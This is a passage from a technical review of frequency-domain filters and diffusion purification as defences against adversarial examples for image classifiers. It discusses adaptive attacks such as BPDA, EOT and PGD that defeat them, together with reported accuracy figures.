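The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses only cosine waves. For a row of eight pixels x₀ to x₇, coefficient k is, apart from a constant factor,

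cₖ = Σ xₙ · cos(π(2n + 1)k / 16), summed over n from 0 to 7

When k is 0, every cosine equals 1, so c₀ is the sum of the pixels. When k is 7, the cosine changes sign from each pixel to the next, so c₇ measures the finest detail.

JPEG applies the DCT in both directions to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 64 coefficients per block. Zheng (2020) explains in *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* that the first coefficient carries the block's average brightness, so raising it brightens all 64 pixels equally. The other 63 describe the pattern inside the block. JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies it by the step size again when someone opens the file. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 13 becomes 10 and a coefficient of 4 becomes 0.

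The wavelet transform uses small local patterns, so its coefficients also show where in the image the detail lies. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, turns two neighbouring pixels a and b into

average coefficient = (a + b)/√2

detail coefficient = (b − a)/√2

For an image, the transform does this along the rows and then the columns. Each 2 × 2 block yields one average and three details, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes. The averages form a smaller image, and applying the transform to it gives coarser details.

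Filtering defences mostly follow the same recipe:

1. Transform the image, or each block of it, into coefficients.
2. Set some coefficients to zero, or shrink them.
3. Reverse the transform to get an image again.
4. Classify that image, often with a network trained on filtered images.

Step 2 can drop a fixed set of coefficients or use a threshold T. Hard thresholding sets every coefficient with absolute value below T to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Soft thresholding sets the same coefficients to zero but moves the rest towards zero by T. With T = 0.05, coefficients of 0.12 and −0.03 become 0.12 and 0 under hard thresholding, and 0.07 and 0 under soft thresholding.

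### Which perturbations pass through

If two pixels both have the value 0.60 and an attacker adds 0.03 to the first and subtracts 0.03 from the second, they become 0.63 and 0.57. Their Haar average coefficient stays at 0.849, while the detail coefficient changes from 0 to −0.042. A filter that sets the detail coefficient to zero removes this perturbation and returns both pixels to 0.60.

If the attacker instead adds 0.03 to both pixels, which uses the same L∞ budget, the average coefficient rises to 0.891 and the detail coefficient stays at 0. The filter then returns 0.63 for both pixels, leaving the perturbation unchanged.

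Now suppose a linear classifier gives these pixels weights of 0.8 and −0.2, and the attacker wants to raise the score.

| Perturbation | Rise in score without the filter | Rise in score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03 | 0.030 | 0 |
| +0.03, +0.03 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The defence appears to work perfectly when an attacker ignores the filter and chooses the first perturbation, but an attacker who knows about the filter chooses the second and still gets 60% of the original effect.

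The same reasoning holds for any filter that keeps a fixed set of coefficients. Such a filter is a linear projection, a matrix P that leaves an image unchanged when applied a second time. If δ is the perturbation, then

P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ

so the part of δ that P removes has no effect, and the rest reaches the network in full. For the usual transforms, whose patterns are perpendicular to each other, the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient:

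∇ₓL(Px, s) = P · ∇ᵤL(u, s), evaluated at u = Px

The attacker's gradient is the network's gradient after the same filtering. In the example, P replaces both values by their average, so it turns the gradient (0.8, −0.2) into (0.3, 0.3), which correctly points towards raising both pixels. Ordinary PGD can follow this gradient because nothing masks it. A filter that keeps only the average of each 2 × 2 block in a CIFAR-10 image still leaves the attacker 768 values to change.

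Filtering can reduce the effect of an attack, here from 0.030 to 0.018. But it also removes information the classifier could use, and a network trained on filtered images learns to rely on what remains, which the attacker can still change.

Thresholding isn't linear, because the surviving coefficients depend on the image. But while the same coefficients survive, hard thresholding acts as a projection, and soft thresholding acts as the same projection plus a constant shift. Both have usable gradients almost everywhere. JPEG's rounding does not, so attacking it calls for BPDA. The example also shows why the identity can be a poor stand-in for the filter in BPDA's backward pass. The attacker would follow the unfiltered gradient (0.8, −0.2) and keep choosing a perturbation that the filter removes. The linear filter would be a better stand-in.

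### JPEG, total variation and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of processing ImageNet photographs. Three were simple: averaging the predictions for 30 random crops, reducing each colour value to 3 bits, and compressing the image as a JPEG at quality 75 out of 100. The other two rebuilt the image.

Total variation minimisation drops each pixel with probability 0.5 and looks for the smoothest image z that fits the remaining ones. It minimises

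‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z)

where m is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 0.06 for a row of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.50, and zero for a flat row, so minimising it smooths away small fluctuations.

Image quilting replaces each 5 × 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from unaltered photographs. In the later tests, it picked at random among the ten closest patches. The resulting image contains only pixels the attacker never touched, but the attacker's changes still influence which patches are chosen.

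Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images processed in each way. Their main attacker had the trained network's weights but didn't know the images were processed. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the L2 norm of the attacker's change averaged 6% of the image's norm.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41 | 66.29 | 69.66 |
| FGSM | 49.52 | 31.37 | 39.55 |
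| Iterative FGSM | 43.89 | 40.99 | 33.22 |
| DeepFool | 44.92 | 44.69 | 34.54 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.06 | 48.41 | 30.51 |

JPEG and colour reduction were weak even in this test. Quilting withstood 80% to 90% of transfer attacks that used images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong defence should be random and hard to differentiate. They considered it a disadvantage of adversarial training that attackers can differentiate through the trained network.

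Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against JPEG and colour reduction, and the two together against total variation and quilting. For JPEG and colour reduction, BPDA replaced the transform with the identity function when computing gradients. With perturbations of 1% of the image's norm, the strongest of these defences had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. The new attack reduced it to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

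The text of their paper gives this budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value, but a table gives 0.005. The smaller figure fits better, since 1% of a typical pixel value of 0.5 is 0.005. They also note that quilting may better resist an attacker who lacks full information about it, such as which patches it can use. They attacked each defence only separately, but earlier work suggested that a combination of defences is rarely much stronger than the best one alone.

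### Pixel Deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, added noise of their own before filtering. They reasoned that classifiers tolerate ordinary noise well, whereas adversarial perturbations are fragile. Their defence has these steps:

1. Estimate where the main object is from the network's activations, averaged over its five most likely classes in case the top one is wrong.
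2. Pick a random pixel and replace it with another from a small square around it. Skip this more often where the object is likely to be. Repeat for about 100 pixels.
3. Convert the colours to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and apply a wavelet transform.
4. Soft-threshold the coefficients, reverse the transform and convert the colours back.

The threshold in step 4 adapts to the image. For each group of wavelet coefficients, it is roughly σ²/σₓ, where σ is the assumed strength of the noise and σₓ is the spread of the coefficients in the undisturbed image. With σ = 0.04, a group with a spread of 0.2 gets a threshold of 0.008, and one with a spread of 0.02 gets 0.08. The filter therefore preserves strong edges and removes most of the detail from smooth areas.

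The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on only the images it originally classified correctly. The figures with a defence use a majority vote over ten runs.

| Attack | No defence | Wavelet filter only | Deflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
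| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 |

The deflection alone produced most of the improvement, although it changed only about 0.1% of the pixels. Images that lose their wrong label after so small a change were probably only just across the decision boundary. The table is therefore better evidence that these images were fragile than that the defence is robust. Prakash and colleagues also left out PGD because they thought it didn't scale to large images.

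All these attacks targeted the network without the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, instead attacked the whole system with PGD, using BPDA for the pixel replacement. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0%. They also produced a chosen label 97% of the time, counting a success only if the label appeared in at least nine runs out of ten.

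In the same paper, they also broke the High-level Representation Guided Denoiser, a neural network trained to remove perturbations before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. The denoiser has no random or non-differentiable steps, so unmodified PGD through both networks reduced accuracy to 0%.

The denoiser's designers stated that their tests assumed an attacker unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against such an attacker is of little use. Carlini and Wagner defined this kind of attacker only in order to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak one.

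### The robust sparse Fourier transform

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) addresses a different threat, an attacker with an L0 budget, who may change only a few pixels but by any amount. Frequency filtering suits this budget better than an L∞ budget because a change to one pixel spreads thinly over the frequencies, whereas a natural image concentrates most of its content in a few large coefficients. If an attacker changes one pixel of an 8 × 8 block by 1, the squared changes in the 64 DCT coefficients add up to 1 (with the usual scaling), or 1/64 each on average.

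Bafna and colleagues' defence keeps the k largest coefficients of the image's transform, rebuilds the image from them, and repeats this several times to separate the image from the changed pixels. A classifier trained on rebuilt images then labels the result. The algorithm is designed to approximate the transform of the original image even when an attacker chooses the worst pixels to change. But a close approximation doesn't guarantee the right label, because the classifier may be sensitive to the remaining error.

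"Thwarting Adversarial Examples: An L0-Robust Sparse Fourier Transform" tested two L0 attacks, which change a small number of pixels, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a printed-patch attack on ImageNet. It reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues found this improbable because other researchers had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

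The original tests computed adversarial examples against the unprotected classifier and then filtered them. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the filter and the classifier as one function. Every step of the filter was already differentiable, so they only had to rewrite it in an automatic differentiation framework. They then ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack without further changes.

The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model, so the defence gave no measurable protection. The true median may be lower, because Tramèr and colleagues used a faster untargeted attack instead of targeting each wrong class in turn.

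### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Filters that remove fine detail can work only if adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine detail. For such a filter to be robust, an attacker must be unable to succeed without high frequencies. Even if standard attacks on ordinary networks produce perturbations with a lot of high-frequency noise, attackers may not need that noise to succeed.

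The L∞ budget allows the same maximum change to the Haar averages as to the details. If no pixel changes by more than ε, either kind of coefficient can change by up to 2ⁱε at level i of the transform. An attacker can reach this limit for an average by shifting every pixel in its block by ε in the same direction.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) found that adversarial training made networks more robust to high-frequency noise but less robust to low-frequency changes such as fog and lower contrast. The perturbations that fooled adversarially trained networks also had more low-frequency content than those that fooled ordinary networks. An attack therefore shifts towards the frequencies a network still responds to.

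Sharma, Ding and Brubaker limited the attacker to particular frequencies in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). Against leading ImageNet defences, this restriction helped the attacker only when it kept the low frequencies. Adversarially trained networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The perturbations were visible at the budget of 16/255, so this result is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody would notice.

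In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues concluded that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. They found large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on datasets derived from ImageNet. A filter tuned on one dataset may therefore work poorly on another.

*WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) attacks an image's wavelet coefficients directly. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to chosen groups of Haar coefficients, changes those coefficients, and rebuilds the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on Fashion-MNIST.

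| Coefficients attacked | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38 | 87.88 |
| Averages (low frequency) | 3.11 | 59.04 |
| Diagonal details only | 13.77 | 80.56 |
| All details (high frequency) | 1.03 | 70.04 |
| All | 0.16 | 58.36 |

On CIFAR-10, perturbations in either half of the frequency range were enough to fool the network. On Fashion-MNIST, the low-frequency part of the perturbation caused almost all the harm, which supports the view that which frequencies matter depends on the data.

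The low-frequency attack's perturbations also contained high frequencies, because Anshumaan and colleagues started each attempt from random noise on every pixel. Their step of 0.05 per coefficient moves each pixel of a block by 0.025, so after two steps in the same direction many pixels would exceed the budget of 0.031. Clipping those pixels individually can add more high-frequency detail. The results show that an attacker can succeed by controlling only the low frequencies, but they don't measure how well a perturbation with no high frequencies would do.

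Before most of this work, Prakash and colleagues had similarly written that replacing pixels adds mostly high-frequency noise, but adversarial perturbations do not. They chose wavelets because these worked better than the DCT against the attacks they tried.

### Many resolutions at once

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that compares the image at several levels of detail instead of discarding the fine detail. The classifier receives a stack of copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and small random shifts. It also makes predictions from the network's intermediate layers and combines them with a rule that stops any single overconfident prediction from deciding the result.

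Fort and Lakshminarayanan hoped that an attacker would find it hard to fool all resolutions and layers at once. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, without adversarial training. Attacks on the network also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

The projection argument gives a reason for doubt. Shrinking an image from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels by averaging keeps exactly the Haar averages. A perturbation that is constant within each 8 × 8 block keeps its full L∞ size even when the image is shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Coarse perturbations can therefore reach every copy, and an attacker can use EOT to handle the noise and the shifts.

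Later in 2024, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, found that the defence's randomness and its rule for combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive attack techniques reduced accuracy to below 15% on both datasets at the same budget. Changes that look meaningful to people evidently don't prove that a network is robust.

### Trans-defense

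Newer filters learn what to remove. Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, trained a denoising network that receives an image together with its wavelet details at three scales. It uses cross-attention, in which features from one source determine how much weight to give features from another, to combine the two before rebuilding the image. (Other learned cleaners use diffusion models, some of them in the frequency domain.) Training has two stages:

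1. Train the denoiser to turn attacked images back into the originals.
2. Freeze the denoiser, and retrain the classifier on attacked images that have passed through it.

Pramanick and colleagues chose wavelets because they found more damage in the high-frequency components of attacked images. They didn't simply delete those components, since the classifier also needs them for unaltered images.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 that was 92.11% accurate on unaltered images reportedly kept 83.29% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.05, assuming pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The strongest CIFAR-10 network described earlier in connection with MeanSparse kept 73.71% at a smaller budget of 0.031, so a result about ten points higher needs strong evidence.

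The paper describes no attack that computes gradients through the denoiser, and its wording suggests that the attacks targeted the classifier alone. Its comparison with other defences also suggests that the attacks were weak, because it reports 75.29% accuracy for defensive distillation under PGD on MNIST, years after Carlini and Wagner had broken that defence.

The results without the second training stage are another warning sign, because accuracy was higher under PGD (74.81%) than under FGSM (71.71%), even though PGD should do at least as much damage. If the attacker ignored the denoiser, this may have happened because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, which is harder for the denoiser to undo than PGD's more finely tuned changes.

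Pramanick and colleagues built the denoiser from ordinary neural network layers, so an attacker with the weights can run PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. That attack reduced accuracy with the earlier guided denoiser to 0%. The second training stage might make Trans-defense somewhat more robust, but it appears to train the classifier on perturbations aimed at a different system. Trans-defense's accuracy under an adaptive attack is unknown.

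### A spectral defence against patches

Wavelets may be more useful for finding strong patterns than for removing faint ones. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to protect systems that detect people in photographs. Their attacker prints a conspicuous pattern on a board or on clothing to hide a person from the detector. The pattern may change the pixels it covers by any amount, so a small L∞ budget doesn't apply.

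Such patterns have unusually large wavelet details. The defence, called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), works as follows:

1. Convert the image to grey and apply the Haar transform up to n times.
2. At each level i, combine the three kinds of detail into one strength for every position, and average it over neighbouring positions.
3. Mark the positions where the strength exceeds 2ⁱ⁻¹ · θ, with θ = 0.17.
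4. Blur the original image wherever any level has a mark, and run the detector.
5. Repeat for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and merge the detections.

Different values of n are needed because the same pattern has a different frequency when the person stands further away. Using too many levels would mark whole people as suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues combined ASD with a detector that two of them and a colleague had adversarially trained at ε = 8/255 in earlier work. They reasoned that weak patterns would escape ASD but fail to fool this detector, and that ASD would blur patterns strong enough to fool it.

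They did test three forms of adaptive attack. One computed gradients through both the blurring and the detector, another added a penalty for large wavelet details, and the third kept the pattern's pixel values between 0.415 and 0.585 to stay below ASD's thresholds. The next table gives ASD's lowest average precision, in per cent, under these attacks. Average precision reflects both how many people the detector finds and how many of its detections are right, and it isn't comparable with robust accuracy. The two patch attacks put a pattern on a board or a T-shirt, and the two texture attacks cover the clothing.

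| Defence | Board patch | T-shirt patch | Tiled texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| ASD | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial training | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Adversarial training with a JPEG filter | 52.59 | 8.04 | 25.98 | 39.17 |
| Adversarial training with ASD | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

ASD alone is weak against textures, but combining it with adversarial training worked much better than either defence alone. Adding the JPEG filter to the adversarially trained detector made it slightly worse in every column. Replacing ASD's wavelets with a Fourier transform or DCT of the whole image reduced the result for the board patch from 88.00% to about 55%, the same as adversarial training alone. The benefit evidently comes from locating the pattern within the image, which these global transforms cannot do.

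Zhang and colleagues' argument for combining the two parts assumes that small wavelet details mean a small change to the pixels, but they prove only the converse, that a small change to the pixels produces small details. The two-pixel example shows that the assumption is false, since raising both pixels equally leaves the detail at zero however large the rise. A smooth fade from black to white over 100 pixels would also stay below the thresholds at all three levels, as would a pattern that varies in colour but not in its grey value. Neither counts as a small change for the adversarially trained detector.

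It is an open question whether such patterns could also hide a person from that detector. The attack with the wavelet penalty could have found them, but Zhang and colleagues describe only one penalty strength and no attack built specifically around smooth or colour-only patterns. The evidence for ASD is stronger than for the earlier filters because its designers attacked the whole system. However, they ran all the adaptive attacks themselves, and most of ASD's success depends on a detector that was already adversarially trained.

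## Cleaning images with diffusion models

A fixed filter removes the same kind of detail from every image, so an attacker can put the perturbation into whatever the filter keeps. A generative model might do better because it has learned what natural images look like and can rebuild an image, not just discard parts of it. Diffusion purification uses such a model to remove a possible perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, seemed to keep 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, more than comparable adversarially trained networks. Stronger attacks have since reduced this to between 39% and 48%, and to about 20% if the attacker can make repeated attempts.

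### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, it sees photographs with random noise of many different strengths added and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start from the suspicious image instead:

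1. Choose a time t* between 0, which means no noise, and 1, which means almost nothing but noise.
2. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random noise n, which gives √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Run the diffusion model from t* back to 0. Each small step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

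On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1, which gives an α of about 0.90 with a common noise schedule. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, step 2 multiplies them by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation, which is 0.06 on this scale.

The noise alone doesn't hide the perturbation, so whether the perturbation disappears depends on how the denoiser treats it. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of unaltered and adversarial images less alike, but they didn't prove that the two are close at t* = 0.1. The noise changes each pixel independently, whereas the perturbation is coordinated across all 3,072 values. If every value moves by 0.06, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 3.3 after the shrinking. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32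 in that direction, so the perturbation still stands out by about ten standard deviations.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that purifiers rarely restore the original image. They more often weaken a perturbation by smoothing it.

### Choosing how much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, and too much destroys the content that the classifier needs. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, give figures for DiffPure on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and ε = 4/255:

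| t* | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96 | 40.63 |
| 0.3 | 72.85 | 48.24 |
| 0.4 | 61.71 | 41.67 |

The best t* also depends on the attack, because larger perturbations need more noise. A defender who doesn't know what attack to expect can't choose the ideal value.

Nie and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the unaltered original. The limit equals the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. It is therefore smallest when there is no purification, so it reflects the damage that the added noise does but not its benefit.

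### Why it seemed better than a filter

DiffPure doesn't need adversarial examples or a retrained classifier, so it isn't tied to one kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack, 19.2% under an L2 attack and 4.8% under an attack that shifts pixels. DiffPure's reported accuracies were 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

In one of the original experiments, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version. Robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defence more robust. But as with stochastic activation pruning, the randomness may only have weakened the attack.

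### Getting a gradient through the denoiser

At t* = 0.1, a model with 1,000 noise levels takes up to 100 denoising steps, each a full pass through a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every pass. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory. Attackers have tried four ways around this memory limit.

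BPDA needs no gradient from the denoiser if it treats the denoiser as the identity function on the backward pass. But diffusion purifiers change even clean images much more than JPEG does, so the identity is a poor approximation. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA with EOT.

**The adjoint method** solves a second equation that runs through the process in reverse, so it doesn't need to store the intermediate results. Nie and colleagues used it for their main tests. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

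**A surrogate process** removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, such as five, and backpropagates through those. Although its gradient is only approximate, it gave Lee and Kim a much stronger attack than the adjoint method did. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% with the surrogate and 74.38% with the adjoint method. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.60%, so they recommended PGD with EOT for testing purifiers.

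**Checkpointing** gives the exact gradient but requires extra computation. The attacker runs the whole purification and saves only the image and the random noise at each step. The attacker then goes backwards, recomputing one step at a time, multiplying its gradient into the running product by the chain rule, and discarding the step's intermediate values.

Even with enough memory, the attack takes a lot of compute. PGD with 200 steps, 20 random purifications per step and 100 denoiser passes per purification needs 400,000 forward passes for each image, plus the backward passes. Most tests therefore use only 256 or 512 images, which gives a standard error of two to three percentage points at 45% accuracy.

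### One run, ten runs or a vote

DiffPure classifies an image after a single random purification, so the same image can get the right label on one try and a wrong one on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues found in *DiffHammer* (2024) that 46.3% of their CIFAR-10 test images gave such mixed results under attack. Measured robustness therefore depends heavily on what counts as a success.

Suppose each purification of an adversarial image leads to a wrong label with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows how often the defence would pass each of three tests.

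| Chance of a wrong label per run | One run is right | All ten runs are right | At most five of ten runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

Requiring all ten runs to be right makes sense when an attacker can resubmit an image and needs to succeed only once, for example to log in. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness makes a defence less secure in this situation, and that designers should avoid it where possible.

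This rule also counts failures that the attacker did not cause. On unaltered images, DiffPure was right in 90.98% of runs, but right in all ten runs for only 76.56% of images. A test that uses this rule should therefore also use it to report accuracy on unaltered images.

Measured robustness also depends on when the tester checks the image. Wang and colleagues purified the image ten times at every step of the attack and recorded the worst result. Over 100 steps, each image has 1,000 chances to fail. If each run had a 0.2% chance of failing, about 86% of images would fail at least once. This test is realistic for a spammer with unlimited attempts, but it overstates the danger from someone who gets only ten.

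Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this problem by separating the attack from the scoring. They save the finished adversarial image, purify it again with fresh noise in each of 50 runs, and average the classifier's outputs. This average hardly varies, so it shows whether the attack has changed the defence's typical answer. The scoring rule should match how the service will be used, but testing saved images with fresh noise makes sense under any rule.

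### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2026

The next table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The smaller network is WideResNet-28-10 and the larger is WideResNet-70-16. The fourth column gives the number of random purifications the attacker used at each step.

| Test | Network | Gradient | Purifications per step | What counts as robust | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
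| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Smaller | Adjoint | 20 | One run is right | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Smaller | Surrogate | 20 | One run is right | 46.84 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Larger | Selective, see below | 10 | Average over ten runs | 42.54 |
| | | | | All ten runs are right | 22.66 |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Larger | Exact | 10 | Majority of ten runs is right | 39.45 |
| | | | | All ten runs are right | 17.19 |
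| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Smaller | Exact | 20 | One run is right | 45.69 |
| | | | | Averaged output of 50 runs is right | 42.75 |

Wang and colleagues changed how the attack combines gradients. They argued that the same change to an image can fool some random purifications, while others require conflicting changes, so averaging all the gradients, as EOT does, partly cancels them. Their attack estimates which purifications a single perturbation could fool together and gives those more weight. It then backpropagates through one representative purification, which reduces computation about tenfold. Ordinary PGD with EOT left an average accuracy of 52.73% in the same test.

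In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) traced part of the remaining robustness to programming errors in earlier attacks. For example, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With these errors corrected, the selective weighting no longer helped the attack much. It lowered DiffPure's accuracy under majority voting from 39.45% to 38.28%, a difference of three images out of 256. It weakened the attack on another purifier, GDMP.

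Kassis and colleagues say the defence fails because the denoiser is itself a neural network. An attacker with accurate gradients can choose an input that makes the denoiser produce an image the classifier gets wrong. The attack changes the denoiser's output without changing its weights, so there is no reason to assume that the output is always a harmless natural image.

Accuracy measured on a single run has changed little since 2023. Besides the figures in the table, *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure, and Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% with only ten attack steps. Given the small test sets, these could all reflect the same underlying accuracy. The better gradient in 2023 caused most of the drop from 70.64%. The much lower figures since then come mainly from letting the attacker try repeatedly. Averaging 50 runs doesn't make the defence robust, because a successful attack changes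 the average too.

Errors in the gradient can matter much more for other designs, such as MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the suspicious image only to guide each step. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%. An attacker has to differentiate through the guidance, which itself contains a gradient, and standard software doesn't do this by default. When Kassis and colleagues included this step in the gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% under majority voting and 2.73% when all 128 runs had to be right.

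Testing has improved. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) proposes another purifier and tests it with 200 steps of PGD, 20 purifications per step and exact gradients. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) replace the single denoising run with repeated small updates, each moving the image towards a mixture of two or three denoised versions made at different noise levels. They report better robustness to L∞ attacks than earlier purifiers. They also found that a test can severely overstate the robustness of such methods if the attack doesn't differentiate correctly through the updates. There appear to be no independent tests of either defence yet.

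### Keeping the low frequencies

DiffPure adds noise at every frequency, including those that the attacker barely changed. Pei and colleagues try to preserve these in a method called FreqPure. A Fourier transform gives each wave in an image an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. In the attacks they examined, the damage to both tended to increase with frequency. At each denoising step, FreqPure therefore does the following:

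1. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, and compute the estimate's Fourier transform.
2. Replace its low-frequency amplitudes with those of the suspicious image.
3. Keep each low-frequency phase within a fixed distance of the suspicious image's phase. If the limit is 10 degrees and the two phases are 70 and 40 degrees, the new phase is 50.
4. Leave the high frequencies as the model estimated them, reverse the transform, and continue to the next step.

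With the smaller network, FreqPure was 92.19% accurate on unaltered images, 77.35% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 59.39% under PGD with EOT. The PGD figure is the relevant measure of robustness because AutoAttack had already proved weak against purifiers. Pei and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps, with 20 purifications per step and Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient. They acknowledge that computing accurate gradients remains difficult for their method.

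FreqPure's reported lead over the next-best purifier under PGD is 2.55 points, but this appears to rest on a copying error. The FreqPure paper lists DiffPure at 56.84%, whereas Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, and the other figures in that row are the same in both papers. If this is an error, FreqPure leads DiffPure by 12.55 points and the next-best method, a purifier by Lee and Kim, by 3.57.

A stronger attack would probably do more damage, because FreqPure copies part of its output directly from an image that the attacker controls. The attacks that Pei and colleagues measured changed mostly high frequencies, but an attacker who knows the method can concentrate on low ones. Lee and Kim found a similar weakness in GDMP, which pulls the purified image towards the suspicious one. The table gives GDMP's accuracy in per cent without this guidance and with guidance based on each of two similarity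 measures.

| Guidance | Unaltered images | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance made GDMP more accurate on ordinary images but much less robust, although evaluation with BPDA barely showed the drop in robustness. FreqPure's phase limit and high-frequency reconstruction may protect it better, but this needs testing with exact gradients. No independent group appears to have published such a test.

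Kassis and colleagues showed that low-frequency changes can defeat purifiers that aren't designed to preserve them. Their attack changes neighbouring pixels together and uses a measure of visual similarity to limit the result. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy with the smaller network to 2.73%, even under a majority vote of 128 runs. These changes can exceed 8/255, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

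### Comparison with adversarial training

The next table compares purifiers with an adversarially trained network at ε = 8/255. Both use the smaller WideResNet, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51 | 66.01 | 63.38 |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 |
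| FreqPure | 92.19 | 59.39 | 77.35 |

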